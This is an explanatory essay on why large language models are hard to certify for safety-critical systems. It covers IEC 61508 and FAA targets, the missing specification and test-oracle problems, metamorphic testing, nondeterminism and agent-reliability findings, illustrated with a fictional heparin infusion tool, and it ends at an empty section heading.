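# Why language models are hard to certify for safety-critical systems without monitoring

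## What certification asks of a safety-critical system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do comparable damage. Examples include railway signals, flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and drug pumps. Before such a system goes into service, a regulator or independent assessor normally has to certify it, which means accepting, based on evidence, a claim that it will cause harm very rarely, if ever. The evidence has to exist beforehand because otherwise people would have to use the system to find out how often it causes accidents.

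A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. These models can read material that older software could not, such as a doctor's notes or a pilot's report, which makes them attractive for safety-critical work. They are hard to certify partly because they make mistakes, but mostly because an assessor needs evidence that the system is safe, and developers might be unable to provide it even when a model is safe enough for its task. Although a model is hard to certify on its own, a larger system that contains it may be certifiable if another part stops the model's dangerous outputs.

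### The claim

Assurance is the work of justifying a safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that certain harmful behaviours will not occur, or will occur no more than, say, once in a million demands. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act, such as one press of a brake pedal or one request to a language model. The bound is on frequency because risk depends on both how bad a harm is and how often it happens, and engineers can seldom make a harm such as a plane crash less severe.

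*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) calls for claims of dependability to be explicit. No system is dependable in every respect, so a claim has to name the property, the level of reliability (preferably as a number) and the assumptions about the surroundings on which it depends. A failure probability is the chance of a dangerous failure on one demand drawn from real use, and it has no definite value until somebody states which inputs occur in real use and how often, which engineers call the operational profile. The same brakes may have one failure probability on dry roads and a very different one on ice. The stated conditions under which a system is approved to operate are its operational design domain.

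Engineers also have to decide what the system should do. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) lays out the traditional sequence. Engineers first describe the environment, which for an autopilot includes the aircraft, its aerodynamics, the weather, and the sensors and how they fail. Then they write down the effect the system must have on that environment, such as holding altitude within a given range.

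### What counts as a failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard distinction between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. Suppose a programmer writes a faulty unit conversion into a drug pump, which is a fault. When a nurse enters a dose in micrograms, the pump stores the wrong number, which is an error. If the pump then runs ten times too fast, it has failed. If a later check rejects the number, the error does not lead to a failure. Many errors stop before anyone outside the system notices them.

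A system can also fail while meeting its specification, because the specification was wrong or incomplete. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter on safety standards, points out that the official terms include no word for software that meets its written requirements but acts inappropriately in circumstances they don't cover.

Failures also differ in their consequences. A train that halts for no good reason has failed into a safe state, a condition in which it harms nobody. A dangerous failure is an output that would cause harm if someone or something acted on it. Certification puts its bound on dangerous failures, so a system can be unreliable and still meet its safety target.

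### Targets per demand and per hour

An emergency shutdown valve may sit idle for years, so the useful measure is how likely it is to fail when called upon, whereas for a flight control system, which works all the time, it is dangerous failures per hour. The main general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that under this standard, a safety function that acts no more than once a year, such as a household smoke alarm, is in low demand mode and has a target probability of failure per demand. A function that acts more often, or continuously, has a target rate of dangerous failures per hour.

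The standard grades targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, with level 4 the strictest.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

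The lower ends of the SIL 4 ranges, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, are also the best figures a builder may claim for a single safety system. The IEC regards them as the limit of what engineers can achieve with relatively complex systems.

Aviation uses similar numbers. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, ties the permitted frequency of a failure condition to its severity. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for conditions that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people on board, and on the order of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic conditions, meaning multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. Each limit is an average over the whole operating life of every aircraft of the type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours.

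The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight. The agency treats probability targets as a supplement to engineering judgement, so a design that meets them may still need other evidence.

For software the numbers have an odd status. Hardware wears out and breaks at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software does not wear out. It fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, and it fails whenever the triggering conditions come up. The IEC calls such failures systematic and concedes that in general nobody can quantify their probability. Its solution is a kind of bargain: a builder who has met all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling such mistakes may claim the target failure rate. So when a manufacturer puts a SIL on a piece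 of software, the number usually reflects how carefully people developed it, and no one has observed the rate itself. That bargain presupposes software that people specify, design and check step by step. (The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third edition, and the draft on BSI's website brings some classes of AI software into its scope.)

### Three kinds of evidence, and the safety case

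To show that equipment works properly under its approved conditions, an applicant to the FAA may use analysis, tests, or service experience with comparable equipment on other aircraft.

Analysis means reasoning from the design. To build a fault tree, for instance, an engineer starts from the accident, works backwards to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and then combines their probabilities. This requires a design that a person can follow and components with known failure rates.

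Testing means running the system and checking what it does. This requires a test oracle, which is a rule, reference answer, person or other program that determines whether an output is right. A few tests of a physical object can show how it will behave in many untested conditions, because physical behaviour is mostly continuous. For example, a bridge that carries forty tonnes will also carry thirty-nine. Software may handle one input and crash on a very similar one, so the National Research Council warned that limited testing of software rarely gives compelling evidence about all conditions. Claiming a lower failure rate also requires more failure-free testing. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and lets applicants rely instead on development assurance, a programme of planned checks for mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The checks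 are more rigorous where the possible consequences are worse. IEC 61508, however, makes testing the main method for validating safety-related software, which *Verification and Validation (V&V)* describes as astonishing for software that has to be ultra-reliable.

Operating history is the record of the same or a similar system in earlier use. It is persuasive only to the extent that the earlier use resembles the new one. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable there, but engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where its assumptions about the environment no longer held, and the rocket was lost.

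This evidence means little without a safety case, the structured argument that connects it to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and industries from car making to healthcare have since adopted them. The argument starts from a top claim, such as "this pump will not deliver a harmful overdose more than once in a specified number of infusions", and divides it into narrower claims about the motor, the alarms, the software and the people using them, until a particular test, analysis or record supports each one. An outsider can then find the weakest part of the argument and challenge it. The National Research Council's rule of thumb was that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth of what building it cost.

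### A language model as a component

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A user or another program supplies text called a prompt, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This choice, called sampling, usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Developers can remove most of this variation by always taking the most probable token, but the reply can still be wrong.

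Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous quantity of example text, then adjusting them further with examples and ratings of good replies. No one writes down the correct output for each kind of input and builds a mechanism to deliver it. An engineer can trace an ordinary pump controller's dose limit to a requirement and the lines of code that implement it, but a language model has no such lines. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that systems developed this way cannot currently be understood well enough for analysis, and they prefer to surround the model with simpler components that can stop it.

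### An invented example: the infusion tool

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group uses a tool built around a language model to read doctors' and nurses' free-text notes and propose an infusion rate for a drug pump. The tool's safety target is at most one dangerous failure per million requests. A dangerous failure is a proposed rate that would harm the patient if the pump ran at it. Clumsy wording in the explanation does not count, nor does a rate that is slightly off the ideal but well within the safe range. The tool handles two million requests a year, so the target allows an average of up to two dangerous failures a year.

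The tool and its numbers are fictional, but the hazard is real. In its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists delivering too much or too little fluid among the problems that users report most often, and recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case.

The SIL table's per-demand figures apply only to functions that act at most once a year. The infusion tool acts about 228 times an hour, so it has to be judged by failures per hour. Its target of one dangerous failure in a million requests is stricter than the best per-demand figure, which is one in a hundred thousand. Per hour, though, the target works out at roughly 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures across the whole service, some 23 times worse than the weakest limit for SIL 1. To reach that limit, the tool could fail dangerously only once in about 23 million requests. If a thousand pumps shared the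 requests equally and an assessor counted hours for each pump separately, the same tool would fall in the SIL 2 range. These comparisons are only for scale, since IEC 61508 does not apply to medical equipment that complies with the IEC's own medical series. The same behaviour can look excellent or poor depending on the unit, so a safety claim has to state the unit.

### Certifying the model or the system around it

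Whether the one-in-a-million target applies to the language model or to the whole system that delivers the drug makes a large difference. The FDA defines an infusion pump system broadly, to include the pump, the tubing, any connected network, the patient, the user and the surroundings. The National Research Council stated that dependability is not an intrinsic property of software, and that a system can do what it must despite egregious flaws in its components. A system can also fail when each of its parts works as required. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident at least partly to unforeseen interactions between such parts.

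Industrial practice has long allowed a component of modest reliability in a very safe system, as long as the protection is independent. In a version of the standard's first part, the IEC (1997) let builders leave an ordinary control system outside the safety requirements if they claimed a dangerous failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour for it and kept it separate from the safety system that protects against its failures. A common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a weakness, defeats this protection. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

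People also belong inside the boundary if safety depends on them. If a nurse has to approve each proposed rate, the National Research Council would want an estimate of how often the nurse acts as required. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify flight crew error, and instead asks whether the crew can recognise the problem and respond in time.

### Two meanings of monitoring

A monitor is anything that watches a system while it operates. One kind, a guard, can block an output or switch the system to a safe state before harm occurs. In the infusion example, a guard could be a fixed dose limit that blocks any rate above the maximum for the drug. The other kind, field monitoring, collects evidence about failures and near misses across all the systems in use, over months and years. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes field monitoring through adverse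 event reports and inspections of manufacturers.

"Without monitoring" can thus mean without a guard or without field monitoring. If there is no guard, every dangerous proposal reaches the nurse or the pump, and the model has to meet much or all of the one-in-a-million target by itself. If there is no field monitoring, the hospital has only the evidence gathered before the tool went into service and cannot find out if that evidence was misleading. Field monitoring cannot replace the earlier evidence, however. If the tool were ten times worse than its developers claimed, it would produce about twenty dangerous proposals in its first year, and the hospital would discover the true rate only by putting patients at risk.

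## Free text in, free text out: the missing specification

Engineers normally test software against a specification, a written description of what the program should do with each kind of input. Nobody has such a description for a component that turns free text into free text, and most standard testing methods depend on one.

### Testing an ordinary pump controller

Suppose a pump controller calculates an infusion rate from three numbers that a nurse types in: the patient's weight, the dose per kilogram and the concentration of the drug. It accepts weights from 2 to 200 kg in steps of 0.1 kg, and applies a lower dose limit to patients under 40 kg. An engineer can divide all possible weights into four classes: below 2 kg, 2 to 39.9 kg, 40 to 200 kg, and above 200 kg. One test from the middle of each class and one on each side of the three boundaries make ten tests, which represent all 1,981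 weights the controller accepts and those it should reject.

DO-178C, the main guidance on software for civil aircraft, asks for tests of this kind. It defines an equivalence class as a set of inputs for which testing one value is as good as testing any other. Cantone (2020), in *Equivalence Class Testing*, a US Navy report, proposes a rule for finding such classes: two inputs belong together if they send the program along the same path through its code. In the pump controller, every weight from 40 to 200 kg goes through the same few lines, so an engineer can read those lines and see why 70 kg will work if 80 kg does. (The rule isn't airtight, because a formula can still go wrong at extreme values, which is one reason to test the boundaries too.)

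Some faults appear only with particular combinations of settings. Kuhn, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describes a failure that occurred only when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), all or nearly all software failures involve between one and six factors. This greatly reduces the number of tests needed. For example, six settings with five values each have 15,625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen tests include every pair of values.

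Engineers also measure code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, and trace each test to a requirement. According to a discussion paper from EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, test cases for airborne software should come from specific requirements and not merely exercise particular paths through the program.

### Why the number of inputs is not the difficulty

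A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000²⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, different sequences of 200 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. If a note has twenty places where the writer could choose among five equivalent phrasings, it has about 95 trillion versions.

A huge number of possible inputs does not by itself make a program hard to test. Any program that reads a 416-byte file has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and engineers test such programs all the time. For example, a program that counts the commas in a file treats each character the same way whatever surrounds it, so a few tests and a look at the code are enough to settle whether it works. Its inputs have a known structure, which lets one test stand for an enormous number of others. A language model's inputs may also have a structure that would allow this, but nobody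 knows what it is.

### Two notes about heparin

Heparin is a drug that prevents clotting and so makes bleeding worse. Suppose the infusion tool receives these two notes:

- **Stop note:** "Heparin running at 12 ml/h. Gums bleeding. Hold heparin until evening bloods."
- **Continue note:** "Heparin running at 12 ml/h. Gums not bleeding. Hold heparin there until evening bloods."

Similar wording is a bad guide to which notes call for the same rate. In hospitals, holding a drug usually means withholding it, while holding it at a rate means keeping it running. The right answer is therefore 0 ml/h for the stop note and 12 ml/h for the continue note, although the notes differ by only two short words. A doctor could also write "Oozing from the mouth, so no more heparin for now, will decide after tonight's tests", which has little wording in common with the stop note but calls for the same rate.

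An engineer could instead group notes by meaning, such as orders to stop and orders to continue. Clinicians could sort a few thousand test notes this way, but no one could write a rule that sorts every future note, because that rule would already do much of the tool's job. The larger problem is that even if the model answers one stop note correctly, nothing in its design gives an engineer reason to expect a correct answer to the next.

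For the pump controller, that reason was the shared path through the code. A language model performs the same arithmetic on every token of every note, and only the numbers change. By Cantone's rule, all notes would fall into a single class and one test would be enough, which is absurd. Some models send each token through only some of their parts, but training sets those routes, so they don't correspond to anything in a requirement.

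Testing combinations has a similar problem, because a note has no fixed list of settings to combine. A tester can make up a list (drug, unit, abbreviation, negation, spelling mistake) and try every pair, which will probably reveal some faults. But NIST's rule is an empirical finding about ordinary software, so it doesn't guarantee that a misreading depends on at most six features of a note, or that the tester's list includes the features that matter.

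### Covering the code, or the neurons

Code coverage is of little use here. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, notes that a single random input can easily run all the code of a machine-learning model, because the model's decision logic is learned from training data rather than written by a programmer. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring coverage of neurons instead, the small units of calculation that make up a neural network. It counted a neuron as covered if at least one test drove its output above 0.75. Ten random inputs ran 100% of the code for every network in the experiment, but never covered more than 34% of the neurons.

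Neuron coverage is harder to achieve, but it matters for safety only if test sets with high coverage miss fewer dangerous faults. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites preliminary experiments that found no significant correlation between coverage measures and a network's performance or its robustness to attack. It also notes that a test set may cover many neurons simply because it shares the training data's biases. Most of this work concerned other kinds of neural network, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) says the use of these measures on current types of language model is largely unexplored.

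*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests choosing tests that cover the range of meanings in prompts. Software converts each prompt into a list of numbers and groups prompts with similar numbers, and the tester draws cases from every group. This should help the tester notice, for example, that the test set contains no notes about children. But passing one test doesn't show that the model will handle the rest of the group correctly, and the two heparin notes might well be in the same group.

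### The gap between the requirement and the model

The hospital can still require that the tool never propose a rate that would harm the patient. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is feasible to identify the hazards of an AI system with a specific job and to write requirements that address them. In conventional engineering, a specification then defines how the software will behave to meet those requirements. Reviewers check the specification against the requirements, and the code against the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI components to lack a specification, and without one reviewers can make neither check.

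The closest substitute for a specification is the prompt, the developer's instructions to the model. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompt as both a specification of the input and something that modifies the software's behaviour. Adding the sentence "Treat 'hold' as an order to stop" may correct the answer to the stop note but make the answer to the continue note wrong, and the developer can find out only by running both. In ordinary code, an engineer could look up which cases the new line affects.

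### Deciding whether an answer is right

The pump controller's test oracle is a formula, which the tester uses to calculate the correct rate and check the controller's against it. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that for a language model, the expected output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

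If the infusion tool answers in prose, then "Stop the infusion", "Set the rate to zero" and "Pause heparin until the result is back" are all correct answers to the stop note. A test that accepts only one exact sentence will reject the other two. Ma and colleagues recommend adding looser methods, such as scoring answers for similarity of meaning or having another language model judge them. But a dangerous answer can be very similar to a safe one. "Restart heparin before the evening result" differs from "Restart heparin after the evening result" by one word.

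An answer may also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, gives the example of an instruction to treat bacterial meningitis with an antibiotic, plus a second drug to reduce the risk of complications. A model might summarise this as an instruction to give the antibiotic. The patient would then miss the second drug, but a checker that compared each statement in the summary with the original would find no contradiction.

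*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) separates two things that a specification can provide: a description of the task and a way to verify the result. The question "What is the longest river in the world?" describes its task clearly, but a person who needs to ask it probably can't tell that "Mississippi" is wrong. The infusion tool's task, proposing the rate that the note calls for, is about as clear, but verifying the result requires someone who can read the note at least as well as the tool should. In practice that person is a clinician, whose time limits how many tests the developer can run. If competent clinicians disagree about what a note means, the tester has no right answer to compare the tool's output with.

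Randomness matters less than one might expect. Stoica and colleagues point out that a specification can describe a random system exactly, as engineers do for queues, and testers can then check the system with statistics. Dobslaw and colleagues suggest running each test several times and choosing a pass rule that fits the requirement. A format requirement fails if any run breaks it, while a politeness requirement might pass if most runs comply. A dosing tool would need every run to pass. Even then, repetition only catches answers that vary, so a model that misreads the stop note every time would appear stable.

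### Testing without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing is the most developed way around the oracle problem. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For instance, replacing "bleeding" with "oozing" in the stop note shouldn't change the rate. The tester doesn't need to know the correct rate, so one such relation can serve as the oracle for any number of automatically generated tests, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) emphasises.

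In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and a version of Mixtral. The tasks included answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On average, the method reported a violation in 18% of the tests. The researchers also had an answer key, so they could see what the method missed. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, usually because the altered input led to a similar wrong answer. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The method therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers. Some of those answers were probably acceptable but missing from the key, which is another instance of the oracle problem.

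Many violations were also false alarms. The researchers examined 967 by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. Often the alteration had changed too much, as when a program meant to introduce a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul". Cho and colleagues contrast relations in natural language, which are closer to guidelines, with a mathematical relation in which x² and (−x)² must be equal and any difference proves a fault.

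These are older models, and current ones should make fewer mistakes, but the test will still miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. If a model takes "hold" to mean "keep running", it will propose 12 ml/h for both the "bleeding" and the "oozing" version of the stop note, and it will pass. Metamorphic testing takes little effort and caught some faults that the answer key missed, but a clean result shows only that the answers are consistent.

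### Making the model fill in a form

A developer can replace free-text output with an output schema, which defines the form an answer must take, such as a drug name from a fixed list and a rate between 0 and 30 ml/h. Asking for the schema in the prompt is a weak way to impose it, because the reply may not fit. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono warn that many tools for structured output don't guarantee the requested structure either.

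Constrained decoding does guarantee that the output has a valid form. As the model produces its answer, a separate program tracks which tokens could still lead to a valid result and sets the probability of all others to zero. In the field for the rate, for example, the model can produce only a permitted number. If the answer isn't cut off and the program has no bugs, the form will be valid for every one of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which no amount of testing could establish. This guarantee is possible because it comes from ordinary code around the model, which, as Ma and colleagues note, engineers can still test by ordinary means.

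With a schema, a tester of the infusion tool can compare two numbers instead of judging prose, and the hospital can apply fixed rules to the rate before it reaches the pump. But 0 and 12 are both valid entries, and the schema doesn't determine which one is correct for the stop note. Stoica and colleagues note more generally that these formats mostly describe an output's syntax and little of its meaning. A badly designed schema can also add a hazard. If it requires a number and has no option to refer the note to a clinician, the tool will propose a rate even when the note doesn't contain one.

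Developers could use a form for the input too, with separate fields where doctors enter the drug, the dose and the order to stop or continue. That would bring back input classes and boundaries, but an ordinary program could then do the job without a language model.

### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Some tasks come with a way to verify the result. Stoica and colleagues give the example of solving x³ − x = 0, where anyone can check a proposed solution, whatever its source, by substituting it into the equation. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that it doesn't matter how an AI system produced a plan, schedule or piece of software code if the output satisfies a verification tool that engineers have built and assured in the conventional way.

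I think this is the strongest objection to the argument from free text, and it succeeds wherever such a tool exists and tests for the right property.

In the infusion tool, the model could extract the dose, weight and concentration from the note, and ordinary code could calculate the rate, so the arithmetic could be tested conventionally. Deciding whether "hold" means stop or continue is harder to test, because checking the answer requires interpreting the note just as producing it does. The argument from free text therefore applies to tasks of interpretation, and much less to tasks whose answers can be checked independently.

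### People also work from free text

Free text alone can't rule a component out of safety-critical work. Nurses act on free-text notes every day, and regulators license them without a specification of how they read those notes.

People trust nurses partly because of how humans deal with unclear language. According to Stoica and colleagues, people ask questions, draw on experience of similar tasks, and learn what particular colleagues tend to mean. A nurse who reads "hold heparin" beside a note about bleeding gums knows what usually happens next on the ward, and can phone the doctor if in doubt. Language models can do some of this if developers give them the patient's chart and let them ask questions. Stoica and colleagues also suggest generating several answers and treating disagreement among them as a sign that the request is ambiguous, although this won't reveal a misreading that every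 answer repeats.

The institutions around the nurse provide other support, such as supervised practice, second checks and a licence that a regulator can withdraw. A hospital can also put second checks around a model and take it out of service. But nurses differ from one another, so if one misunderstands "hold", a colleague may notice, and the mistake endangers only her own patients. If a thousand pumps depend on a model that misinterprets "hold", they are all exposed to the same error, which is a common-cause failure.

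A licence also doesn't certify that a nurse will make at most one dangerous mistake in a million notes. Comparing models with people may justify using a model where hospitals already tolerate human error rates and have ways to catch the errors, but it doesn't show that the infusion tool meets its much stricter target.

A nursing exam, like a test set, covers only a small sample of cases. Examiners accept this because they know from long experience that a person who understands an order to stop a drug will nearly always understand the same order in other words. A language model's answers can change when only the wording does, so certifiers need separate evidence that its performance on the sample will carry over to other cases.

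## How language models fail unpredictably

A safe system can contain a component that often fails, as long as its engineers know when to expect the failures. They can then keep the component away from those cases or have the system fall back to a safe state. Language models make this difficult in four ways, all of which people call unpredictability. The same prompt can produce different answers. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change the answer. A model can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at much harder ones. Wrong answers also often look just like right ones.

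### The same prompt, different answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which the model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

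The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide the arithmetic among a chip's processors depends on the size of the batch. The same request from a hospital could therefore produce slightly different probabilities at noon and at midnight. This usually doesn't change the output, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the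 text builds on that token.

Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that its order stayed the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Developers who control their own servers can therefore remove this kind of unpredictability if they accept slower replies. That would help a hospital investigate an accident, because it could replay the request and get the same answer.

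### Repeated attempts at longer tasks

Variation matters more for an agent, which is a language model that software allows to act in steps, such as searching a database, reading the result and then changing a booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. A revised version of the paper added models released as late as May that year.

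The researchers tested agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline by talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times. They set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer that setting.

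For each task, they calculated outcome consistency from the share of attempts that succeeded, *p*:

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on four out of five attempts has *p* = 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three out of five gives 0.04. Five out of five and zero out of five both give 1, because the score measures whether the agent gets the same result each time. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate agents that succeed equally often but differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its owner can find those tasks and keep the agent away from them, which isn't possible when it fails on different tasks each time.

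The 15 models scored between 0.55 and 0.87 for outcome consistency, averaged over both sets of tasks, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 on τ-bench, which implies that it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on five to seven of the 26 tasks. A tester who ran each task once would have recorded some of those five to seven as passes.

The agents mostly used the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more in which one they use.

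### Harmless changes of wording

To test sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each task. They divided each agent's success rate on the paraphrases by its rate on the originals and capped the result at 1. Averaged over both sets of tasks, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. In separate tests, they injected faults into a fifth of the agents' tool calls, and renamed database fields and changed date formats. Most agents coped well with both tests. Though one might expect the reverse, they handled broken tools better than reworded instructions.

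When the wording of tasks changed, most of the recent models performed only slightly worse on τ-bench, but several performed much worse on GAIA. The airline tasks in τ-bench allow only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. In GAIA, agents search the open web, where reading a question slightly differently may lead to an entirely different search.

The ratio can also hide changes, because an agent still scores 1 if a paraphrase breaks five tasks and fixes five others. A certifier would need to know which answers changed. A study of simpler questions examines this more closely.

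In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 short questions, some with images, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but keep the logic and difficulty the same. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original. They then asked each of 18 models every question six times, without access to tools.

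The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. By that standard, the same five models succeeded on an average of 86% of the four-version families, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% on single tries to 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some questions and the researchers counted refusals as failures. In a safety-critical system, a refusal may be a safe way to fail.

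The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed mostly in a systematic way, on particular inputs, as ordinary software does. It got 2.2% of answers wrong, and if those errors had fallen at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row for only about 70% of families. It did much better because it got roughly the same 2% of questions wrong on every try and almost never got the rest wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions that it failed only sometimes.

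Nobody can tell which inputs those are. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, 61% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, it failed on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Together, the 18 models gave 78 wrong answers to it in 108 tries, but only 11 wrong answers to the other three versions combined. One weight between 40 and 200 kg can stand for all the others when testing the pump controller, but correct answers to three versions in this family are little evidence that a model will get the fourth right, even though people who checked the family by hand found that all four had the same logic.

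Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. This makes the exam good for finding weaknesses, but its error rates don't apply to everyday requests and are useless for estimating how often those weaknesses matter in a hospital.

### Hard tasks right, easy tasks wrong

A language model's success on hard tasks is not a safe basis for assuming it can do easy ones. People who can do the hard parts of a job can nearly always do the easy parts, so examiners concentrate on the hard ones. A driving examiner who has watched a learner merge onto a busy motorway, for example, doesn't then check that the learner can tell a red light from a green one. Kelly and colleagues point out that AI has performed at gold-medal level in the finals of a leading university programming contest and has helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes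 problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Yet several models failed an exam question that asked how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

In a comparison of people and models on 19 types of question, the types that people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two rankings. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest types for people but among the hardest for models. On the final exam, questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that one person missed.

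On the original questions in the final exam, a single person working without a calculator was right 91% of the time, which is worse than the best models. But hospitals have long experience of the mistakes people make, and have arranged their forms, alarms and second checks to catch them. If a model makes fewer mistakes but in different places, some of those checks won't catch them.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. A Claude model classified the errors, and when a Gemini model repeated the classification, the share was 72%. More than half of the questions included an image, but that alone doesn't explain the high share. Giving models more time to reason also helped much less with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for 16 correct answers in a row from 55% to 98% on mathematics and algorithms, but only from 67%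 to 70% on vision.

An infusion tool would avoid most of these errors if it read typed notes rather than photographs of handwritten charts. Models still make some errors on text, however, and the nine best scored between 83% and 97% by the same standard on families without images. In 8% of all wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. The word "there" in the continue note about heparin is such a detail.

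### Errors without a warning

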